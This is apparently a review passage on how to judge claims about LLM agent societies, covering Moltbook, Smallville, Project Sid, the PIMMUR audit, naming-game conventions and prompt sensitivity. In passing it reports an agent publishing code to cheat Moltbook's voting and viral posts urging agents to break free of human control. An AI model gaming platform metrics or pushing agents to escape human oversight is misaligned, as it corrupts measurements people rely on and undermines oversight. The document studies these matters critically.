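Unreliable computers can also disrupt an agent's rhythm. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own Moltbook agents on a 20-minute schedule. An unbroken week would have given each agent 504 sessions, but each got about 400, and the researchers restarted some by hand after server trouble or rate limits. The agents' rhythm broke even though nobody told them what to write. A laptop closed at night would have the same effect. This is also a problem for Zhang and colleagues, who found that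 activity peaked in American and European business hours and inferred that people run most agents interactively.

Fast automation can look irregular too. Among the 100 busiest accounts that were still active at the end of the Passau study, 99 had uneven gaps between actions, yet most of them acted faster than any person could. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues pooled posts with comments, which Li deliberately did not, so this isn't a direct test of Li's classification, but it does refute the general assumption that irregular timing indicates a human.

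The method can also mistake an owner's idea for an agent's. If an owner writes "promote my coin every four hours" once and then leaves, the agent posts at perfectly regular intervals, but the idea is still the owner's. Li found that one cluster of posts about minting a cryptocurrency called CLAW was mostly autonomous. Zhang and colleagues found a single operation that posted an identical CLAW-minting command 2,411 times under 136 names.

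Li had no posts of known origin to check the timing classes against. Signs of human influence in the text of the posts, such as advertising, were not significantly associated with those classes, so the main check came from an unplanned outage. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the human-run agents came back first.

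But the shutdown itself makes agents look irregular. An agent that posts every four hours without fail, then can't post for 44, might have gaps of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 44 hours. Their mean is 12 and their standard deviation is 16, so the agent's coefficient of variation is 1.33. Any agent that posted before the shutdown and promptly after it has a long gap in its record, whoever was running it. Li mentions no correction for this, and without one the test would come out much as it did even if no owner had prompted anything. Li's figures for shorter periods fit this suspicion. Within the three days after the restart, when no agent's record contained the shutdown, the autonomous share was 47.9%. Li attributes that figure to heartbeat-driven agents returning before human-run ones, which contradicts Li's explanation of the first figure.

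To Li's credit, the paper notes that the work took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI coding tools and may contain errors. The idea is still good, but somebody needs to try it on agents whose prompts are known.

### Who started the religion?

Li also traced six viral themes: consciousness, Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency, secret languages and talk of "my human". For each, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest post that contained one, and looked up the timing class of its author. Three authors were irregular, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify. This is the basis for the finding, repeated in news reports, that no viral phenomenon came from a clearly autonomous agent.

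This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only four of the posts' authors could be classified, and only 15.3% of classifiable agents count as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time. The earliest post with a keyword also may not be the one that went viral. For consciousness, the earliest post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for an unprompted system, but language models readily produce such essays.

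Li's second piece of evidence is that the themes faded after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. A theme counted as "likely human-seeded" if its author was irregular *or* if its share of posts more than halved. Hostility to humans met the second criterion, falling from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But "my human" also fell by nearly three-quarters, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". A steep fall therefore doesn't show that people were behind a theme. The news and the mix of agents had also changed, which could explain some of the decline.

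The founding post of Crustafarianism, on 29 January, announced that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets remained. Its author's timing was irregular, and Li finds the joke too human for a machine. But the owner of the founding agent says that it happened "while I slept", according to Astral Codex Ten. Li and the owner could both be partly right if the owner suggested a religion in the evening and the agent built it overnight. The owner's messages to the agent would settle this, but they are not public.

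### One platform, opposite headlines

Zhang and colleagues report that, over nine days on Moltbook, 27,269 agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organized religion. In the same abstract, they report that the agents' social life was an illusion. The first finding comes from counting keywords, such as 19,988 mentions of religion, though a keyword may not make a post religious. The second comes from counting who replied to whom. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions, and 88.8% of comments answered the original post rather than another comment. Both counts can be correct, because a model can write about a church without talking to anyone in it. Crustafarianism, the largest faith, had 51 subscribers and 153 of the 137,485 posts.

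Zhang and colleagues did not have the agents' prompts, so they had no evidence for the word "spontaneously". Their popularity figures are also suspect. The four highest-scoring posts had up to 730,718 votes each, about 27 for every agent in the data, and another agent had already published code for cheating the voting system. Three of the four posts came from the accounts EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan. These three and a fourth account wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's earlier data, almost all on one day and often seconds apart on the same post. Li considers the four accounts a coordinated bot farm. The top posts urged agents to break free of human control, but their vote counts are poor evidence of what agents like to read.

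The finding that agents seldom have back-and-forth exchanges is better supported. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the site for 40 days, collecting 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments, and found 3.3% reciprocity, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. In 91.4% of the discussions, the original poster never came back to comment.

The platform's instructions offer another explanation for them, separate from the owners and the agents' nature. Until about 1 March, the checklist that every agent downloaded contained no step for checking replies to its own posts. The platform's operators could change behaviour across the site by editing such files. When they told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by 48%, although other instructions changed at the same time. They also moved replying to the top of the list, but agents did not return to their own threads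 any more often in the four days of data that followed. The missing instruction may therefore be only part of the reason.

A headline about agents founding a religion and one about people faking it can be based on the same posts. Reporters who wrote that agents founded a religion looked at the text, while those who wrote that people faked it looked at who could have caused it. They also used different standards of autonomy. Much of Moltbook may count as autonomous if the only requirement is that nobody typed the agent's post, but very little can if nobody can have suggested the subject either, because the platform suggested subjects to everyone.

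### The secret language of 2017

The fear that agents would invent a private language had a precedent. In the summer of 2017, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they developed a secret language. The chatbots came from *Deal or No Deal?*, an experiment Mike Lewis and colleagues had published that June. Two programs bargained over books, hats and balls, which were worth different points to each program. They first learned from human negotiations, then practised against each other for points.

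When both programs kept learning during this practice, their sentences drifted away from English, producing lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". They were rewarded for points, not grammar. The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they let only one program learn while the other stayed fixed. This change of method was reported as the "shutdown".

The programs produced the strange sentences themselves, but the researchers' choice of reward made those sentences possible, and the alarm came from the press. Readers could check all this because the paper described the training and the fix, whereas Moltbook has no equivalent record.

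### What a study must log

Posting times are a substitute for records that the harness and the platform could keep. Each way a person can be behind a post leaves a different trace.

| What a person may have done | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Invented a screenshot | No post with that text and time in the platform's database |
| Posted directly with the agent's key | No model output that matches the post |
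| Altered the post later | The database's history of edits |
| Told the agent to post | The owner's message in the prompt, with its time |
| Put the subject into the agent's personality or memory | Dated versions of those files |
| Suggested the subject to all agents | The version of the platform's instructions that the agent downloaded |

The most important record is the full input and output of every call to the model, with a note of whether the scheduler, another agent or a person triggered it. Each post needs an identifier that links it to its call. The log should also include failures and manual restarts, and show which agents share an owner. The harness should send each record to an independent store as soon as it is made, so that owners can't delete an embarrassing prompt.

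Researchers who study somebody else's platform can't obtain most of this. They can still enter their own agents, as *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* did, then leave some alone and prompt others by hand. If Li's method classified those agents correctly through a server failure and a change in heartbeat, its results for other people's agents would deserve much more trust.

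## Did the behaviour arise among the agents, or was it put in?

Even a complete log showing that a language model wrote every post and chose every action doesn't prove that the agents developed the behaviour among themselves. The designers may have introduced it through instructions, roles, tools or starting conditions (*planted behaviour*). The set-up may contain *demand characteristics*, cues from which a participant can infer what the experimenter expects to see. Or the model may reproduce a result because its training data included that result or the experiment (*data leakage*).

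None of these is fraud, because every simulation needs starting conditions. A designer who wants to watch a rumour spread, for example, must give an agent a rumour. The mistake is to count that rumour as something the agents invented.

### The Valentine's party

The best-known event in Smallville, the Stanford town of 25 agents, is a Valentine's Day party. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) report in *Generative Agents* that the agents spread invitations, asked each other out and arrived together at the right time, starting from "a single user-specified notion" that one agent wanted to hold a party. But their description of the set-up includes more than that single notion.

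| What the designers supplied | What the agents added |
|---|---|
| Isabella's plan for a party at Hobbs Cafe, with the date and time | Isabella invited customers, decorated the cafe and got Maria to help |
| Maria's secret crush on Klaus | Maria invited Klaus, who accepted |
| Sam's candidacy for mayor | Seven other agents learned of it |
| A biography for each agent, with family, friends and opinions of the neighbours | The pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of 300 |

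The evidence for the right-hand column is good. After two simulated days, the researchers asked every agent whether it knew about the party. Thirteen did, including Isabella, and the researchers found the conversation where each of the other twelve had heard about it. Five of the twelve invited agents came. Of the seven who stayed away, three had other commitments, and four had expressed interest but never planned to go.

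Maria asking Klaus on a date is weaker evidence of spontaneity than the invitations. In their introduction, Park and colleagues attribute both the date and the party to a single seed, but they later mention that they had also written Maria's crush on Klaus. They didn't report a run without the crush, so nobody knows whether she would have asked him without it. They compared versions of the agents with parts of the memory system removed, but that experiment measured how believable the agents were in interviews, and all the versions drew on memories from the same two days.

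Some of the town's sociability probably came from outside the biographies and the conversations. Park and colleagues suspect that *instruction tuning*, the training that makes a chatbot follow requests, made the agents too cooperative. Isabella rarely refused when other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party. Nobody wrote this agreeableness into a prompt, but it would help any invitation spread.

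### Religion, taxes and jobs in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the AI company Altera, is subtitled "Many-agent simulations toward AI civilization". Altera placed groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft. According to the abstract, the agents developed specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and engaged in "cultural and religious transmission". Altera itself supplied much of the religion and the taxes, but less of the roles.

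The religion was Pastafarianism, an existing parody faith that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. In a single 500-agent run, Altera appointed some agents as priests and gave them a fixed doctrine to preach. "Transmission" is therefore the right word, and a headline saying the agents founded a religion would be wrong. Even the transmission is hard to interpret, because Pastafarianism is well known on the internet and an agent that hears one sentence about it can supply the rest of the creed from its training data.

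Altera also introduced the taxes. Its researchers wrote a constitution that required agents to put a fifth of their goods into a common chest, and they appointed "influencers" to campaign for or against the tax. The agents could suggest amendments and vote on them. They didn't invent taxation, but it is interesting that they complied with the tax and revised it under political pressure.

The evidence that behaviour arose among the agents is strongest for their roles. A Chinese feature, Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), describes a village of 30 agents who shared the goal of surviving and building up the village together but had no assigned jobs. Within 20 minutes, the researchers could sort the agents' activities into 15 occupations, such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith. When they removed the software module that let agents infer one another's goals, the agents' work became more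 alike, and an agent that meant to farm might soon switch to mining. So the division of labour depended on the agents taking account of one another.

But the kinds of jobs depended on the instructions. When Altera changed the shared goal to military defence, scouts and strategists appeared, and when it changed the goal to art and culture, curators and collectors did. *Project Sid* also reports that, in another experiment with 50 agents, introverted agents had fewer social connections. Altera had assigned the personalities, so this mainly shows that the agents acted in line with them.

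### The guards at Stanford

Participants in experiments often look for clues to what the experimenter wants, and many try to provide it. The psychologist Martin Orne named these clues demand characteristics around 1960. They can produce a behaviour without anyone planting it through an instruction, because participants can work out the study's purpose and act accordingly.

The Stanford Prison Experiment is famous in psychology partly for the dispute over how much of the behaviour the experimenters put in. In August 1971, Philip Zimbardo's team built a mock prison in a university basement and randomly assigned young male volunteers to be guards or prisoners. Some of the guards became so abusive that Zimbardo stopped the planned two-week experiment after six days. His team reported that the guards had received only minimal guidance and that the prison situation had produced the cruelty, much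 as a company might report that its AI agents turned to crime when left alone.

The French researcher Thibault Le Texier went through the experiment's archives and interviewed 15 participants. His *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) reports that the guards had received precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners. At a briefing before the experiment, Zimbardo told them that they could create boredom, frustration and some fear. Many of the prison's rules came from a mock prison that students had run a few months earlier. David Jaffe, who had led that project, became the warden at Stanford and urged a reluctant guard to be tougher for the sake of the study. Nobody told the guards that they were subjects of the experiment too, so they could think of themselves as the researchers' assistants.

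Zimbardo and his co-author Craig Haney defended the original study. They pointed out that the researchers had forbidden physical violence, and argued that asking guards to be firm is not the same as asking them to invent humiliations. The guards also behaved very differently from one another, although they had all attended the same briefing. These points reasonably support the claim that some guards added cruelty of their own, but not the claim that the situation produced the cruelty without the experimenters' help.

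Four years after the experiment, the psychologists Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi tested its demand characteristics by describing the set-up to students who had not taken part and asking what the researchers were trying to show. About four in five guessed the hypothesis, and about nine in ten expected the guards to be hostile. The guards could easily have made the same guess, though the test can't show that they acted on it.

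### Asking the models what the study is for

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), by a team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, addresses the same kind of question for language-model simulations on a much larger scale. In a preregistered review, the team checked 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026 against six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

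| Principle | What it requires | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another and not to a summary written by the researchers | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The instructions don't push agents towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
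| Unawareness | The model can't tell what the study is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researchers compare the result with data about people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

These percentages leave out simulations whose papers gave too little information to judge. Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six principles, and 91.1% clearly broke at least one.

For the Unawareness test, the team gave each simulation's instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer the simulation's goal. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. Huxiu reports this figure and the 50.6% for steering prompts, and both match the version of the study dated 11 September 2026.

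Recognition varied widely by type of study. The models recognised about 95% of the simulations based on bargaining games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse. They recognised 25% of the open-ended agent societies, the category closest to Smallville and Emergence World, but that category contained only ten simulations. Demand characteristics of this kind therefore seem a greater danger in bargaining games than in open-ended societies.

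The team also argues that the problem is getting worse as models improve, because older models recognised only 50.8% of simulations in its pilot study. But the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of 39 papers, so the choice of papers may explain part of the rise. Running the old and new models on the same instructions would show whether newer models recognise more simulations.

The 50.6% is much less reliable than the 65.2%. The team got it by asking the six models whether each simulation's instructions contained unnecessary steering. GPT-5.6 Terra found steering in 72% of the simulations and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 27%, so the average depends heavily on the choice of judges. People also judged 33 of the simulations, and the models' mean agreement with them was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often objected to assigned personality traits that the human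 judges considered legitimate. The abstract says these prompts "pre-determined the outcome", but the judges had only looked for content that could influence it.

### What happened on rerunning

Reading a prompt can't show how much it mattered, so the team also reran five published experiments with the suspected flaws removed.

| Experiment | Main change | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
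| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed the news | 33% |
| Social balance | Replaced a list of friends and enemies with conversation | 61% of relationships among three agents were balanced | 34% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on accurately | Messages slowly lost their meaning | They lost it faster |
| Herd effect | Replaced a tally of others' answers with a discussion | Agents often switched to the majority's answer | They switched less often |
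| Network growth | Hid how many friends each agent had and let agents talk | A few agents collected most of the friends | The same pattern |

The team writes in the abstract that the collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse", but the results are less dramatic. Belief in the fake news fell by about two-fifths, and a third of the agents still believed it. Balanced relationships became less common but did not disappear. The introduction lists the loss of meaning in the telephone game among the effects that vanished or reversed, but the loss was greater in the rerun. The pattern of network growth appeared again, though the rerun had 300 agents instead of 2,500.

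The fake-news experiment is the most convincing of the five, because the team changed so little. The original researchers had told the agents that people often show confirmation bias and that they "should demonstrate a similar tendency". Agents repeated this instruction in their reasoning before accepting the news. Without it, they more often asked for independent verification or used what they already knew, for instance that hurricanes don't form at the equator. The team also told some agents to prefer information that contradicted their beliefs. Agents given neither instruction behaved more like this group than like the original one. A difference of 16 percentage points remained after the team reworded the prompts.

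Another possible explanation for the social-balance result is that the agents lacked information they needed. According to the theory behind that experiment, people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies of each other. The original prompt gave the theory away by listing who liked whom, so the team made agents infer these relationships from conversation. This hid the experiment's purpose, but it also hid what an agent needs to know to keep its relationships balanced. A person who didn't know that two of their friends were enemies would fail the test too. The herd experiment has a similar problem, because a discussion shows the majority's view less clearly than a tally does.

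The five reruns also can't show what share of the literature would fail, because the team chose papers that had released their code and broken at least one of the two principles on steering and awareness. The team's conclusions apply to simulations used to make claims about human behaviour, and it exempts studies that only describe how a group of machines behaves. In those studies, a planted behaviour is still something the machines did, but the researchers can't call it spontaneous.

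### Agreeing on a letter

The dispute over data leakage is about a much simpler society than Smallville, with no town, no biographies and almost nothing to plant. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, studied whether agents can agree on a name for something without a leader. They used the *naming game*, which works like this:

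1. The software picks two agents at random from a population of 24.
2. It shows each agent the rules, a list of ten letters in random order and a record of the agent's last five rounds. Each agent chooses a letter.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The software adds the result to both records and picks another pair.

The prompt describes a game with one partner and doesn't mention a population. Yet in experiments with each of four models, the whole population came to use the same letter, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on a single letter.

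Some letters won more often than others. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, which is consistent with chance, yet their populations favoured M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias* because it appeared in groups whose members had seemed unbiased when tested alone.

Their figures show where the bias came from. After a match, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a clash it almost always switched to its partner's. If agents always did this, a Q-player and an M-player who clashed would swap letters, and players who matched would keep theirs. The number of M-players would never change, so the group could never agree.

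Real agents departed from the rule unevenly. An agent that met an M-player after matching on Q switched to M 93.6% of the time. An agent that met a Q-player after matching on M switched to Q 84.1% of the time and kept M 15.9% of the time. When two such agents clash, the number of M-players therefore rises from one to an average of 0.936 + 0.159 = 1.095. Over many clashes, this surplus can move the whole group to M.

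### Did the models already know the answer?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections. The first was that the simulation's code contained a rule from the classic naming game, under which agents who match on a word discard all their others. If so, the rule itself would produce the agreement.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the rule as a standard part of the game. The researchers could have given a stronger answer from their own data. The original paper describes agents as seeing the full list of letters every time, and the agents repeated a successful letter in about 99.4% of cases, with similar results in the full simulations. If the software had removed the alternatives, this figure would have been 100%.

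The second objection was data leakage. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up reminded them of, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most of the models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everybody would converge. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents might be reproducing training data about such games, and that no one could tell this apart from a convention the agents had developed themselves.

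Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the models had misunderstood the situation. When the researchers asked several models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. The models' advice to "lock in" the first successful choice would also work badly in a population, because different pairs would lock in different letters. So the models weren't following a known method for reaching global agreement.

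The researchers also pointed to an experiment in which they added agents who always used the other letter to a population that had already agreed on one. Once there were enough of these agents, everyone else switched. The share required ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. A model that had memorised where the game should end, or learned that players should stick to a successful choice, would not be expected to switch.

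Barrie and Törnberg are right that the models have learned about this family of games, and that agreement alone is poor evidence of spontaneity. But they don't show that this learning caused the agreement. "Observationally equivalent" is too strong, since it means that no observation could separate the two explanations. The published literature on coordination games doesn't report that populations of Llama 3.1 are biased towards M over Q, so the models can't have copied that result from it.

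The reply works less well against a broader kind of leakage. A model may have learned from its training data to repeat a choice that works and copy its partner when the choice fails. That habit would make agents switch when they meet a determined minority, just as a new convention would. Flint Ashery and colleagues can rule out a memorised ending, but nobody who uses an ordinary language model can rule out learned habits, because all of its behaviour depends on training. People also learn their habits, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention research in which economics students played closer to the textbook prediction than others did.

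The study supports the claim that groups of language-model agents can reach conventions that no single agent chose. It gives much less support to any theory of how people form conventions, even where the results match. The theory was probably in the models' training data, so a match isn't an independent test of it. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that they don't treat the agents as stand-ins for people, though they compare the results with human experiments. They also acknowledge that leakage is a real problem for other games. When they asked models about the ultimatum game, most gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

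### Tests that separate the explanations

Four changes to an experiment can help show where a behaviour came from. The table gives the result to expect if the behaviour has only one cause. In practice it often has several, so a change may weaken the behaviour without eliminating it.

| Test | Planted | Demand characteristics | Data leakage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run agents that never interact | Remains | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
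| Shuffle partners or their messages | Remains | Remains | Remains | Weakens |
| Use an unfamiliar game | Remains | Weakens | Weakens | Remains |
| Remove the suggestion | Disappears | Weakens if the wording was the cue | Remains | Remains |

**Agents that never interact.** The simplest test is to look at what an agent does before it interacts with others. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, every population agreed on the letter A. But lone agents also overwhelmingly chose A, so interaction isn't needed to explain the agreement.

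A lone agent with an empty memory is not always a fair comparison, however, because it has nothing to respond to. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied how political posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents. They first asked the model, one query at a time, whether it would share a post that a given number of its contacts had shared, repeating each question 200 times to estimate a probability. With these probabilities, they could predict how far a post would spread in the full simulation without calling the model again, including the point at which it would suddenly take off.

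The prediction worked only if the question stated how many contacts the agent had. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same proportion, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Researchers who left out the number of contacts would get the group's behaviour wrong and might attribute the error to some unexplained property of the crowd. Baumann and Starnini's agents had no memory of earlier decisions, so agents in a town like Smallville would be much harder to predict this way.

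The naming-game researchers have since used a similar method. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how a single agent responds to every possible memory, then simulated groups from those records. Lone Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". This reversal followed from responses that the researchers had measured one agent at a time. "Unbiased individuals" in the earlier study therefore means individuals who are unbiased before they have any history. The group's bias arose because the agents built up histories by interacting and the model responded unevenly to those histories.

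**Shuffled partners.** If agents develop something together, the result should depend on whom they meet and what they hear. Agents in the naming game already meet at random, so researchers would have to shuffle the messages, for example by replacing each partner's letter with a random one. If the population still agreed on a letter, the agreement would come from a preference of the model, because the agents would have no information about one another. In a simulated town, researchers could swap conversations between two runs and see whether friendships and feuds form anyway. They should also vary the order in which agents act and what each knows at the start, because, as Li and Tao argue, such details can dominate the outcome.

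**Unfamiliar games.** Barrie and Törnberg propose inventing a game that can't have been in the training data. They doubt that disguising an old game with strange symbols would work, because the model could still recognise its structure. Inventing one is difficult, since it must also be relevant to human behaviour for the results to interest social scientists. An easier option is to keep the familiar wording and reverse the payoffs, so that agents earn points for choosing different letters. Agents that still converged would be repeating the familiar game's usual outcome instead of responding to the new payoffs.

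*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, because their training data should contain nothing about experiments devised later. These models are small, so a behaviour might disappear because they can't play the game well. A modern model of similar size would be a useful comparison.

The easiest test is usually to rerun the simulation without the suspicious sentence in its instructions, then with the opposite sentence, and compare both results with the original. The fake-news rerun is a good model. The simulation must still work without the sentence. Deleting Isabella's plan for a party wouldn't reveal much, because Smallville would probably just have no party. Deleting Maria's crush on Klaus would leave the party intact and show whether she invites him anyway. The equivalent would be a town without priests in Project Sid, and a prompt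 without the reward for punching in Emergence World.

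## Would the result survive another run or another wording?

Taking a suspicious sentence out of a prompt changes the agents' information or goals. A result may also change when researchers rewrite a prompt without altering its meaning, for example by turning a paragraph into a list. This is called *prompt sensitivity*. Results also vary between runs with identical prompts, as they did in Amar's supply chain. A claim about what agents tend to do needs a result that holds across both rewritten prompts and repeated runs.

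### One persona, three layouts

A team at the University of Southern California tested how much the layout of a prompt can matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and score as follows:

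| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 point each |

Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. But two players who always cooperate finish with 30 points each, and two who always defect finish with 10.

Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as two sentences of prose, as four bullet points and as a small table, and ran each version 30 times. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted persona than with the prose one. The drop was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

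In October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, printed the exact persona texts and a stricter analysis, which paired runs by seed and corrected for the number of comparisons. The main result held. GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% with prose to 23.0% with bullets, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 62 to 88 points. The follow-up also compares all three layouts (changes in cooperation, in percentage points):

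| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

The last column is the best evidence that layout matters by itself. The bullets and the table contain the same four instructions in the same words, except that the table adds labels such as "Goal" and "Style", but GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more often with the table. Gemini behaved alike with the bullets and the table but differently with the prose, which mentions "staying competitive" in passing rather than as a separate instruction. Gemini may have responded to this small difference in meaning, which would be less alarming than a response to layout alone.

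Unreadable replies could also have contributed, because the software recorded a defection whenever it couldn't read a reply after one retry. A layout that produced more garbled replies would therefore score lower on cooperation. The team logged these failures and released its data, so outsiders can check how common the failures were.

Other changes to the prompt mattered less. When the researchers described the two choices as cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person, GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 points more often than under the standard description. Showing agents the history of the game as a table or as sentences, with or without running totals, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points. Gemini's cooperation shifted by up to 14 points, but it varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. The layout of the persona mattered much more than the layout of the memory,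 which would have been hard to guess in advance.

### How a small difference grows

Repeated play can turn a slight change in an agent's inclinations into a large change in the outcome. Suppose two agents each cooperate until the other defects, then defect for the rest of the game, and each also has a 2% chance of defecting unprovoked in any round. Over ten rounds, they will cooperate in 84% of their moves on average. If the chance of an unprovoked defection is 10%, the figure falls by about 39 points to 45%, because most games now contain an early defection and the retaliation lasts until the end. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the same change would lower an agent's cooperation by only 8 points, from 98% to 90%.

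To look for this effect, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that chose at random, and one that copied its opponent's previous move. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs, compared with 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. The switch also had a larger effect on Claude and Gemini when they played copies of themselves, but its effect on DeepSeek fell from 10 points against the programs to 1 against a copy.

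Interaction between agents can also hide a difference. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed between the prose and table personas by an average of 59 percentage points against the programs, but by only 1 percentage point when the agents played each other. In the May paper, table agents earned 2.00 points more per round than prose agents against the program that always cooperated. Two points is the most anyone can gain by defecting against a cooperator, so the prose agents must have cooperated almost every time and the table agents almost never. A researcher who watched only pairs of identical agents would have thought the two personas were equivalent.

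Interaction may not be the whole explanation, because the two settings used different prompts. An agent facing a program was told that its opponent followed a fixed policy. An agent facing another agent was told that its opponent was also a model "with the same prompt framing", which could itself encourage or discourage cooperation. Comparing first-round moves is one way to separate these explanations, because neither agent has yet seen the other move.

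### An echo chamber of 100 agents

The second experiment by Ye and colleagues is closer to an agent society. It places 100 agents on a simulated social network, each with a short biography and a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Agents have about eight connections on average, but a few, called hubs, have many more. A run lasts 15 rounds. In each round, an agent has a 30% chance of becoming active. An active agent sees up to five recent posts from its neighbours and can then post, repost, reply or stay silent.

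The researchers measured in two ways how much agents kept to their own side. The first was the share of reposts and replies that went to agents on the same side. The second was assortativity, which is 0 if agents interact without regard to opinion and 1 if they interact only with their own group.

The researchers first changed who was connected to whom, while keeping each agent's number of connections the same. In the network least sorted by opinion (assortativity 0.142), 46% of interactions stayed within a side. In the two networks where more neighbours shared an opinion (0.247 and 0.287), the share was 54%. In another test, they changed which agents were the hubs. The same-side share was 69% when the hubs were opponents of regulation and 76% when they were supporters. These networks were about as sorted by opinion as the middle network in the first test, where the share was 54%. The researchers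 do not explain why the hub networks' figures are so much higher.

### When sensitivity is a finding

The results changed with the network, but this doesn't count against the simulation. Who knows whom is part of the social world, and theories of echo chambers predict that it matters, so a good model should respond to it. The claim should be narrower, for instance that echo chambers form in this simulation only when neighbours already tend to agree.

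The layout of a persona, such as whether its biography uses bullet points, has no counterpart in the social world. If layout changes the result, the simulation is partly measuring how a model responds to prompt formatting. Ye and colleagues call such changes context-irrelevant, and call changes that do have a social counterpart context-relevant. The boundary isn't always clear. For example, they class the number of posts in an agent's feed as irrelevant, although real platforms choose how much to show their users.

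Stability alone isn't enough. An agent that always cooperates is perfectly stable, but only because it ignores everything in the prompt. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) proposes a two-part test called *selective robustness*. An agent should behave the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and should respond in the expected direction when the social situation changes.

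Researchers tested this with an agent that manages a hospital's emergency supplies and decides whether to keep a batch or transfer it to another hospital. In one version, a regional arrangement covered both hospitals. In the other, each had its own local arrangement. The numerical payoffs were the same, but the researchers expected more transfers under the regional arrangement. They worded each situation in four ways and varied the background information. When the prompt explained how the arrangement applied to the decision, both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra were much more likely to transfer the batch under the regional arrangement. Sol's decisions also varied less across the four wordings, but Terra's did not. In one of the local conditions, Terra's probability of a transfer was 89.9% with one wording and at most 0.9% with each of the other three.

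This pilot tested a single decision, with one agent at a time and two models from the same company. No independent readers checked that the four wordings meant the same thing, so the one that gave different results may have suggested a duty to share. Even so, a researcher who tried only the other three wordings would have reported near-perfect stability.

### What the October follow-up changed

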